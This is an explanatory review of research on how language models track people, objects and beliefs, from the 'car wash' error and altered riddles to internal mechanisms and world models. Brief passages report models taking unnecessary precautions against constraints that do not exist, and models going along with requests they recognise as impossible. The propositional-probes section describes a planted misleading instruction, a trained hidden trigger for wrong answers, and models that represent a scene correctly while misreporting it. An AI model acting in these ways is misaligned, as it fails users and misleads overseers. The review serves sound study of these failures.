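All ten models were more likely to act on a nonexistent constraint than to miss a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, which would put it first in an ordinary ranking, but it ranked fourth by selectivity. GPT-5.4 took unnecessary precautions nearly a third of the time.

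DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is well within the margin of error. So are the differences between the raters and the next three models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The raters also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues dropped the scenarios on which the raters disagreed. People are probably more selective than GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, but the results don't show that they are more selective than the best models.

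Some models still made the car-wash type of error. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose the right action 47 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. There were only 16 such scenarios, and the car wash itself seems not to have been among them. The candidate scenario with the car wash's identifier was rejected because it failed human validation even after a rewrite. Along with the 71.5 per cent in Wunderlich's poll, this suggests that the most famous example of the error is less clear-cut than it looks.

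### Do better prompts help?

The first study of how to fix the error appeared ten days after Kévin's post. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each of six prompts. With no extra instructions, the model recommended walking every time. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference.

Giving the model details about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised its score to 30 per cent. Having it use STAR, a job interview framework that sets out the situation, task, action and result in order, raised the score to 85 per cent without adding any facts. Combining the two gave 95 per cent.

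Jo traces the improvement to how the model described the task. In all 17 correct answers under STAR, the stated task was mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it was about the person. Once the model had written that the car needed to get there, "drive" became a more likely conclusion.

The improvement didn't carry over to a longer prompt. In March, Jo (2026) tested STAR on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. With a ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 100 trials of a follow-up check. When STAR was part of a commercial interview-coaching program's 60-line prompt, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

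Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for encouraging the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing the instructions. The March study also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so we can't tell how much of the perfect score was due to STAR.

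Neither study included a question for which walking was right, so a prompt that simply made the model favour driving would have looked just as successful. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three general prompts on four models with CORE-100. They told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, which rose by 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal.

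Listing the conditions slightly lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity. The model met real constraints about as often as before but took unnecessary precautions 5 percentage points more often. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. This lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity much more, from 0.84 to 0.53, because the model began acting as if constraints applied where they didn't.

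Li and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lack of improvement to its already high score when the constraint applied. But it could still have gained about 8 points, nearly all in the scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, and the prompts raised its score by less than half a point. The test format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 asks for the answer on the first line, so a model that followed this literally would choose before listing any conditions. Jo suspects that this order caused the errors in March.

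The earlier HOB results are also more favourable to the prompts than this suggests. Listing the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly ten times out of ten from 72 to 82 per cent when the constraint applied, and from 59 to 71 per cent when it didn't. A general shift towards caution wouldn't improve both. For Llama 4 Scout, the same prompt raised the overall score but reduced accuracy from 67 to 57 per cent on the questions with a constraint, which it was meant to help with. CORE-100 is the better evidence because these HOB scores depend on a judge that was less reliable when there was no constraint, but CORE-100 doesn't rule out that STAR would do well in a paired test.

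### Riddles with the trick removed

A familiar riddle can have the same effect as a short distance. In a well-known one, a boy and his father are in a crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If a new version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, the prompt already gives the answer, but a model that relies on the familiar version will still answer "his mother".

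River-crossing puzzles work the same way. Normally, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across one at a time, in an order that stops anything getting eaten. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) used a version in which the boat has three secure compartments, so everything can cross at once.

The idea of testing a program with such changes is older than language models. In 1998, the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed 20 variations on a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river. *LLM+AL* (2025) turned 16 of them into a test. Making the boat a rowboat doesn't affect the solution, but adding a bridge lets any number of people cross. A solver has to work out which details matter with little help from the wording.

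Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 pairs of riddles, each with an original and an altered version. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people, who each answered six of the riddles.

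| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The first column is weak evidence about reasoning, because models have read many riddles along with their answers, while the study excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The second column is more informative. Models looked for a trick in about half of the altered riddles, and all nine did worse on these than on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually recognised that the trick was gone.

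People mostly answered correctly even though they read the same question, "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick. A better defence of the models is that Fascendini and colleagues switched off extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the results apply to quick answers and may not hold for models that can reason at length before answering.

The strongest evidence that familiarity causes the errors comes from a test of memorization. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model did this, the more likely it was to solve the original riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general weakness at riddles would not explain this result, because it would lower performance on both versions.

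Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same error in a larger collection of 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the variations, often repeating the standard solution with reasons that no longer applied. The best of five small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B, solved fewer than half of the puzzles. Small models make many other mistakes, so their scores alone don't show how often a remembered solution caused a wrong answer.

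### Conditions that models notice or read

If models err because a constraint is unstated, stating it should help. In CORE-100, Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Llama 4 Scout's accuracy when the constraint applied rose from 80 to 97 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87 to 98. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. In Jo's first study, by contrast, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 where the car was parked helped much less than having the model state the task, because the car's location is useful only if the model also considers where the car needs to be.

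Models can also recognise that a request won't work and still go along with it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that couldn't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The requests included numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined 55 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 46 per cent of the time. GLM-5.1 did so in 27 per cent of cases, and in another 44 per cent it recognised the problem but went along with the request.

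These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a model had already failed. Every request also contained an impossibility, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Still, in most of its failures, GLM-5.1 identified the problem but didn't act on it, like the models in SimpleToM that correctly said Mary was unaware of the mould but didn't use that information. Training to be helpful may also contribute.

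Explicit instructions can fail because there are too many of them. Jo cites a 2025 study in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 leading models up to 500 instructions at once, each requiring a particular keyword. With 500 instructions, even the best model followed 68 per cent. This may partly explain why STAR worked in a ten-line prompt but failed in a 60-line one, although 60 lines is far short of 500 instructions.

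Instructions to leave something out are also hard to follow because they usually have to name the thing, as the ledger entry about Buzz Lightyear did. The name can then influence what the model writes, as the secret words did in Holtzman and West's experiment.

A condition in the prompt can also have too much influence. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100, which has versions of its scenarios with and without a constraint, such as a drive-through that requires a vehicle. The answers included 96 correct ones to versions without the constraint. GPT-5.4 marked all 96 as correct when the grading instructions contained only the question and the right answer, but it marked 95 of them as wrong when the instructions also described the constraint from the other version.

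## What happens inside a model when it tracks people, objects and beliefs?

The tests described so far evaluate what models write. With open-weight models, researchers can also read the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and change them to see the effect. They have found one mechanism that links a name to a person and another that tracks what a character has seen. They have also found that models tend to combine facts only when the text requires it, which may be one reason a model can fail to use a fact it has available.

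Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3-70B). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds its results to the vector. After the last layer, the vector for the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token. The vectors in between are the activations that probes read.

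### Tying a name to a person

Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, it has to track which person goes with which country. Researchers call this the binding problem. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models from the LLaMA and Pythia families do this with internal tags called binding IDs. The model adds one tag to its activations for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

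In symbols, the activation for a name e in pair number k is

Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

where f(e) represents the name and b(k) is the tag. The countries follow the same formula with their own f and b. If this is right, it should be possible to change a tag without changing the word it belongs to.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B. They estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over many sentences. To swap the tags, they added this difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. The text still placed Alice in France, but the model now answered as if she lived in Thailand. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the text.

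| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags makes them match again, and the model answers correctly again. If the swaps had only damaged the model, a second swap would have made its answers worse. The intervention shows that the model uses the tags to choose its answer, which is its main advantage over a probe.

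The tags also carry over between topics. On a task with three people and three countries, where guessing scores 33 per cent, the model scored 80 per cent when Feng and Steinhardt replaced its tags with ones taken from sentences about fruit. It scored 88 per cent with tags estimated from the original task, 71 per cent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and only 47 per cent with tags from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

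Later work found that models don't rely on tags alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Tags based on the order of the pairs worked well at the start and end of a list but became less precise in the middle. Models compensated with two more precise signals, one based on the word paired with the answer and one pointing directly to the answer. A scene with two people should therefore be an easy case.

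### Tracking what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found that models reuse this kind of tagging to work out what characters believe. The experiments used Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her container.

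They call the mechanism a lookback. The model leaves one copy of a tag next to a piece of information and carries another copy forward to the place where it may need that information. Attention then matches the copies and fetches what is stored beside the first. In Llama-3-70B, this happens in roughly the following order:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for the characters and containers carry tags for their order in the story, so Bob is first and Carla is second.
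2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations for "coffee" hold Carla's tag, her container's tag and a tag marking coffee as the second drink.
3. The question names Carla and her container, which brings their tags to the last token before the answer. Matching them retrieves the tag for the second drink, which stays there from layer 34 to layer 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, another match uses this tag to retrieve the word "coffee".

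To check the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues used another story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the activations for the last token in this story into the model while it was answering the question about the first story. When they did this above layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activations already contained the word.

When researchers copied the activations between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations must have represented something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. An association between Carla and a particular drink could not produce this answer. This result is the best evidence that the model uses a general procedure on these stories.

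Some versions include a sentence about whether one character can see the other. If Carla cannot see what Bob does, the right answer when asked what she believes is in his container is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues took the model's activations for that sentence from a story in which the character could see, and copied them into one in which the character could not. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink in the container. The model had evidently stored who could see whom and used it to determine what the character knew.

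Each of these experiments used only 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. They show how the models succeed, but not how often they succeed or what goes wrong when they fail. Because the stories had only two characters, the experiments also couldn't show exactly what information the model retrieves about the character being watched.

### Two operations behind one line

No published study appears to have run these experiments on a scene like the one on the platform, so applying their results to Mara and Theo is an inference. To write her line correctly, the model has to both link the name "Theo" to the man who picked up the glove and record that Mara doesn't know his name.

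The first operation is ordinary binding. The scene names Theo in its opening words and then calls him "he". When Mara thanks him, matching tags would retrieve the name of the man she is addressing, so a model whose binding works perfectly should write "Thank you, Theo". A model that had lost track of who was who might have written "Thank you, Mara". The mistaken "Thank you, Theo" is therefore weak evidence that the model represents part of the situation.

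The second operation resembles the use of visibility in the restaurant stories, with "they had never met" in place of "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions". But the restaurant sentence is explicit about what Carla can't see, whereas a model has to infer that two strangers don't know each other's names. Prakash and colleagues also asked about a belief and told the models to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware. Mara's line comes with no such question or instruction, and the model has to use what it inferred to suppress a word that binding has just made more likely.

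To separate the two operations, researchers could copy the activations for Theo's introduction from one of the paired scenes proposed earlier into the one that lacks it. If this made "Theo" much more likely in Mara's line, the model would be using a record of what she has heard. If the probability barely changed, binding alone would probably be supplying the name.

### Objects in boxes

The facts in a story also change as it goes on, and a model has to use the latest ones. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) made an early claim that models can do this. It used probes to read the state of a described scene from a model's activations. In one task, the text listed the coloured liquids in seven beakers and then described pouring and draining them. The probe correctly identified the contents of three-quarters of the beakers.

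*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) showed that this score was misleading. In 88 per cent of cases, the beaker either still had its original contents or had been emptied, so there was no need to combine the original contents with later changes. The probe got 87 per cent of these cases right but only 3 per cent of the rest.

Their test uses boxes instead of beakers and checks what the model writes. The text describes seven boxes and their contents, then up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 3 contains", and the answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. In 2023, GPT-3 did no better than a baseline that guessed among objects mentioned alongside the box, and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents. Only GPT-3.5 succeeded, and it was still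 right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to the same box.

GPT-3.5 was trained on computer code as well as text, which Kim and Schuster thought might explain its success. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later repeated the test on open-weight models and found that extra training on code helped.

More recent work suggests that the artificial format made the task look harder than it is. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested models and 48 people on short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. The task was to say where an object ended up. When people had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87 per cent with one object in one place to 65 per cent with three objects moving between three places. Llama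 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both well behind the best models of late 2026, were close to perfect at every level of difficulty.

Even a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people when Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities it gave to a right and a wrong ending. The models also did well when the objects had invented names, so they weren't relying on where such objects are usually found. But the comparison favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and couldn't look back at it while answering, whereas a model's context still contains every word. The question is also easier than the one about boxes, because the answer will often be the last place mentioned together with the object.

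Recent models still differ on harder tests. *PetriBench* (2026) measures reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with very high reasoning effort scored 98 per cent at the easiest level and 86 per cent at the hardest. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 65 and 22 per cent with the same effort, and only 11 and 0.5 per cent with medium effort. Luna's ability to follow the changes, at least, depended heavily on how much it could write before answering.

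### Do models update the scene as they read?

According to the psychological account described earlier, people revise their situation model with each sentence. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in models doing the boxes test. Most of its results come from CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

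They trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, using the activations for the last token before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. A second set predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question was about. These were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model seemed to represent the contents of that one box but not the contents of all seven.

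Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model works through the changes in order, either as it reads the text or from one layer to the next. It seems to gather the relevant objects from the whole text at once, only after it has identified which box matters.

This method led the model to take a shortcut. When it reads "Remove the hat from Box 0", it marks the hat as removed without linking that mark to Box 0. This causes no errors in the original test, because no object is in two boxes. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote cases in which the shortcut should fail. In one, the hat is in Box 3, but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, where there is no hat.

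| Case | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| Text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| Text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the activations brought the object back in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, which confirms that the mark was a major cause. Erasing it helped much less in the third case, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model made fewer of these errors and almost none of the third kind, so size helps. The best current models may not take the shortcut at all.

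Adding a sentence about removing an object made CodeLlama more likely to name most of the objects in the text. The removed object gained the least and so fell behind the others, but its score did not generally drop. If the same happens in fiction, it may help explain why instructions to leave something out can backfire.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about when models update a scene. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then swaps the contents. A model could rewrite both pairs as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could leave them unchanged and, when asked about Box R, look up what was originally in Box S.

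They copied activations between versions of the text in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The results supported the second possibility. Information about the sock came directly from its first mention in the text, while information about the boxes passed through the sentence describing the swap. In Gemma-2-9B, this tracking depended on a small number of attention heads, the units within a layer that each pick out their own kind of information. With only 38 of its 672 heads working normally, the model answered 89 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 34 per cent when the 38 heads were chosen at random.

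These findings may explain why models in earlier sections often applied what they knew about a character only after a question or reminder. For example, a reminder that Mary didn't know about the mould improved predictions of what she would do. If a model assembles facts only when the text calls for them, a question about what Mara knows would lead it to work that out, but the words "Thank you," might not.

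This is still a hypothesis, because the boxes test involves no characters and always ends with a clear request. A model could also learn to treat the start of a line of dialogue as a request for what the speaker knows. The proprietary models that did well in Zhang's scenes may have learned something like this, but researchers outside the companies can't examine their activations.

### How many changes in a row?

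Gathering facts at the end is harder when each change depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under cup A, and someone swaps A with B, then B with C, then C with A. The second swap moves the ball only because the first put it under B. When a model processes a single token, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a model that followed one swap per layer would run out of layers if there were many swaps.

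Writing down the steps gets around this limit. Once the model has written "the ball is now under B", that sentence is part of the context, and the computation for the next token starts again from the bottom layer. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) applies the argument to models given videos of moving cups. The paper's model, trained to write intermediate reasoning before answering, was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

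A model can also process changes faster than one per layer. It can combine the first change with the second while combining the third with the fourth, then combine the two results. Each round doubles the number of changes that a result covers, so n changes need about log₂ n rounds. Seven rounds are enough for 100 changes, because 2⁷ is 128.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that small models can learn this method. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Activation patching showed that the model's answer depended on less and less of the sequence at higher layers, as expected if each result already covers a longer run of changes. Consistent with this, probes could decode longer sequences only at higher layers.

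Some of their models first took a shortcut by working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Three objects can be in six orders, for example, and an even number of swaps can produce only three of them. These models then found the right order by a method like the first. They usually handled long sequences less well. Chance played a large part in which method a model learned, and sometimes only the order of the training data made the difference. None of the models appeared to follow the changes one by one.

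Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, then got sharply worse on longer ones. This suggests that the number of layers rarely limits a large model in practice. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer model could fit 20 rounds, enough in principle for about a million changes. Learning a method that works reliably is harder, and *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes longer chains of moves between boxes as particularly difficult for standard transformers.

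Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use these methods for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found no such layer-by-layer processing in the boxes test, and suggest that models can do without it there because the text names each object that is moved. A limited number of layers can't explain Mara's error, because her scene involves two people who have never met and no long chain of changes.

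### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain enough information to work out the answer, but not that the model uses that information. In the boxes test, for example, Tang and colleagues could tell whether an object had been removed from a box by probing the activations at either the object's name or the box's number, and probing at the box's number was more accurate. Yet the model treated the object as still in the box only when they erased the information at the object's name. Probe accuracy alone would have misidentified where the information the model uses is stored.

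A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the answer. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) points out that simple statistics about which words occur together contain a good deal of information about the world. A probe that finds a city's location in a model's activations may therefore be detecting word associations rather than a representation of geography.

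A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested 72 combinations of tasks and models. In five of them, the experimenter could steer the model's answer even though three methods had failed to read that answer from its activations. So despite the weak result for the full set of boxes, information about the other boxes may have been spread across earlier tokens or stored in a form that a simple probe can't read.

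These limits matter for the cheeseburger study by de Langis and colleagues. They probed each model again at the end of the story, in addition to the probes at the critical sentence and the ratings out of 7 described earlier.

| Model | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Rating if coherent | Rating if incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
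| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A score of 80 per cent on only 50 stories has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the differences between the smaller models mean little. The drop by the end of the story is more convincing because it appears in every model.

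De Langis and colleagues suggest that, despite the drop, information about the contradiction may stay at the critical sentence, where attention can still reach it. This would fit the lookback experiments, in which models leave facts where they arose and fetch them later. But then models asked to rate the story's coherence should have fetched the contradiction, and it hardly affected the ratings from at least three of the six. Asking for true or false instead of a number didn't help.

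Reasoning didn't solve the problem, although the two reasoning models tested had only 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B separated the stories better than most of the others, but R1-Distill-Llama 8B barely did. The reasoning also contained false alarms. For instance, Qwen3 wrote that it was "a bit odd" that a character who went for walks also did other exercise.

Ratings may understate how much the models used the information. All six models gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story, so they would be less likely to write that a character orders a cheeseburger if she is vegetarian than if she eats anything. The information therefore had some influence on prediction, even in models whose ratings didn't reflect it, but it made errors less likely without ruling them out.

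The models also responded more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as a rainstorm in a desert, than when a character acted against an established trait. General knowledge is enough to make rain in a desert surprising, but a reader can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. People took similar times to read the critical sentence in the two kinds of story, 1.97 and 1.91 seconds, though the reading experiment wasn't designed to compare them. The difference in the models' responses suggests that they relied more on general knowledge than on facts given only in the story.

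In some versions, the story explains that Joan had confused Mary with someone else, so the cheeseburger is unexpected but not contradictory. The best probes distinguished these stories from the incoherent ones only 64 per cent of the time, which raises the suspicion that they partly detected surprise. But a probe that detected surprise should easily distinguish the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones, and none did so more than 54 per cent of the time. Neither surprise nor contradiction explains both results, and there are too few stories to settle what the probes detected.

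### When the decoded scene and the answer disagree

The most direct way to find out whether a model has the facts but fails to use them is to decode how it represents a scene and compare that with what it writes. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) presents a method for decoding these representations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method aims to recover the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations. It uses probes to identify the names and jobs, then matches them using the model's binding information.

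The probes were trained on sentences with a fixed form but also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish, which makes it less likely that they depended on particular phrases. The facts still had to come from a fixed list of types, so the method can't discover an unexpected fact about a scene. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection and adds that probing is generally better at finding information than at showing that the model uses it.

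Feng and colleagues then tested the method under three conditions that lead models to contradict the text. In the first, the prompt contained an instruction planted to mislead the model. In the second, training had given the model a hidden trigger for wrong answers. In the third, gender stereotypes affected its answers, much as GPT-3 called Sally "she" after reading that Sally was a man. In all three, the decoded facts still matched the text when the model's answers did not. The researchers conclude that models often represent a situation faithfully even when they misreport it.

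This is good evidence that a model can represent a scene correctly and still answer a question about it wrongly. It is less clear that the same applies to Mara's line. The decoded facts are about the scene itself, such as each person's job, and a model that writes "Thank you, Theo" probably has those facts right already. Testing Mara's case would require a probe for what a character knows, something like Knows(Mara, Theo's name).

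Such a probe may be possible. Prakash and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues decoded different characters' beliefs from a model's activations, and changed the model's answers about those beliefs by altering the activations. In the platform scene, this method could show whether the model represents Mara as knowing the name when it has her say it. If it does, the model is wrong about what she knows. If it doesn't, the model has tracked her knowledge correctly but isn't using it to write the line.

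## Does learning to predict sequences produce a model of the world behind them?

A probe for what Mara knows would be hard to check, because a story rarely specifies everything its characters know. In a board game, the list of moves determines where every piece stands, and a short program can compute the position. Researchers therefore train small transformers on games, routes and orbits, then compare what the models have learned with the true state and rules. Because the researchers also choose the training data, they know it doesn't contain the written rules. Some of these models learn a representation of the board that affects their moves. Others predict almost perfectly on their usual data but make errors when a test goes slightly outside it.

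### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records where the players placed their discs but not the discs' current colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model retrained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves still had an error rate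 of only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares, but the best probe with an extra layer was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the linear probes had failed because the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes trained on that distinction reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

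To find out whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the model couldn't have been recalling a similar game. By the definition used earlier, Othello-GPT has a world model in the strong sense, because the represented board helps determine what it writes.

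However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal near the end of a game, so a simpler rule may be enough there. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its late moves, which suggests that it combines several methods.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. The model seems to combine many local rules rather than use one general procedure for flipping discs. For example, if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the next two squares are occupied, a rule might assign B4, C4 and D4 to that player. This is often right, but other rules have to correct it when it is wrong. Together, such rules can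 produce the correct board nearly every time, so a fragmented model can still represent the board, but it is more likely to fail in unusual positions.

The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

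### Two tests for a hidden state

A low rate of illegal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four. The grid has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

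Their stricter tests apply to any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a transition rule. For each state and token, the rule either gives the next state or marks the token as illegal in that state. "Deterministic" means that the same token in the same state always has the same result.

Take a travel card that holds at most two rides and starts full. A ride uses one, and a top-up refills the card to two. The automaton has three states:

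| Rides left | After "ride" | After "top up" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 left | 2 left |
| 1 | 0 left | 2 left |
| 0 | illegal | 2 left |

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which dates from the 1950s, connects such hidden states with the sequences an observer can see. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is legal if and only if s₂x is legal.

In the smallest automaton for a set of sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations can follow both. Researchers can therefore test whether a model has the right states without looking at its activations.

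The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. On the travel card, "ride" and "ride, top up, ride" both leave one ride. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that each top-up adds two rides. It will count one ride left after the shorter history but 2 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 after the longer one. It will allow "ride, ride" only after the longer history, so it will fail the test.

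The distinction test checks whether the model can tell apart histories that lead to different states. "Ride" leaves one ride on the card and "top up" leaves two. The legal next moves are the same in both cases, so testing single moves isn't enough. The continuation "ride, ride" distinguishes the two states because it is legal only with two rides left. No other short continuation does, since a top-up before the second ride makes the two cards identical. A model that always writes "top up" never makes an illegal move and passes the compression test, but it fails the distinction test.

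Vafa and colleagues score distinction in two ways. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model allows after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats this way that truly distinguish the two histories. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens has a probability above 1 per cent.

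### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

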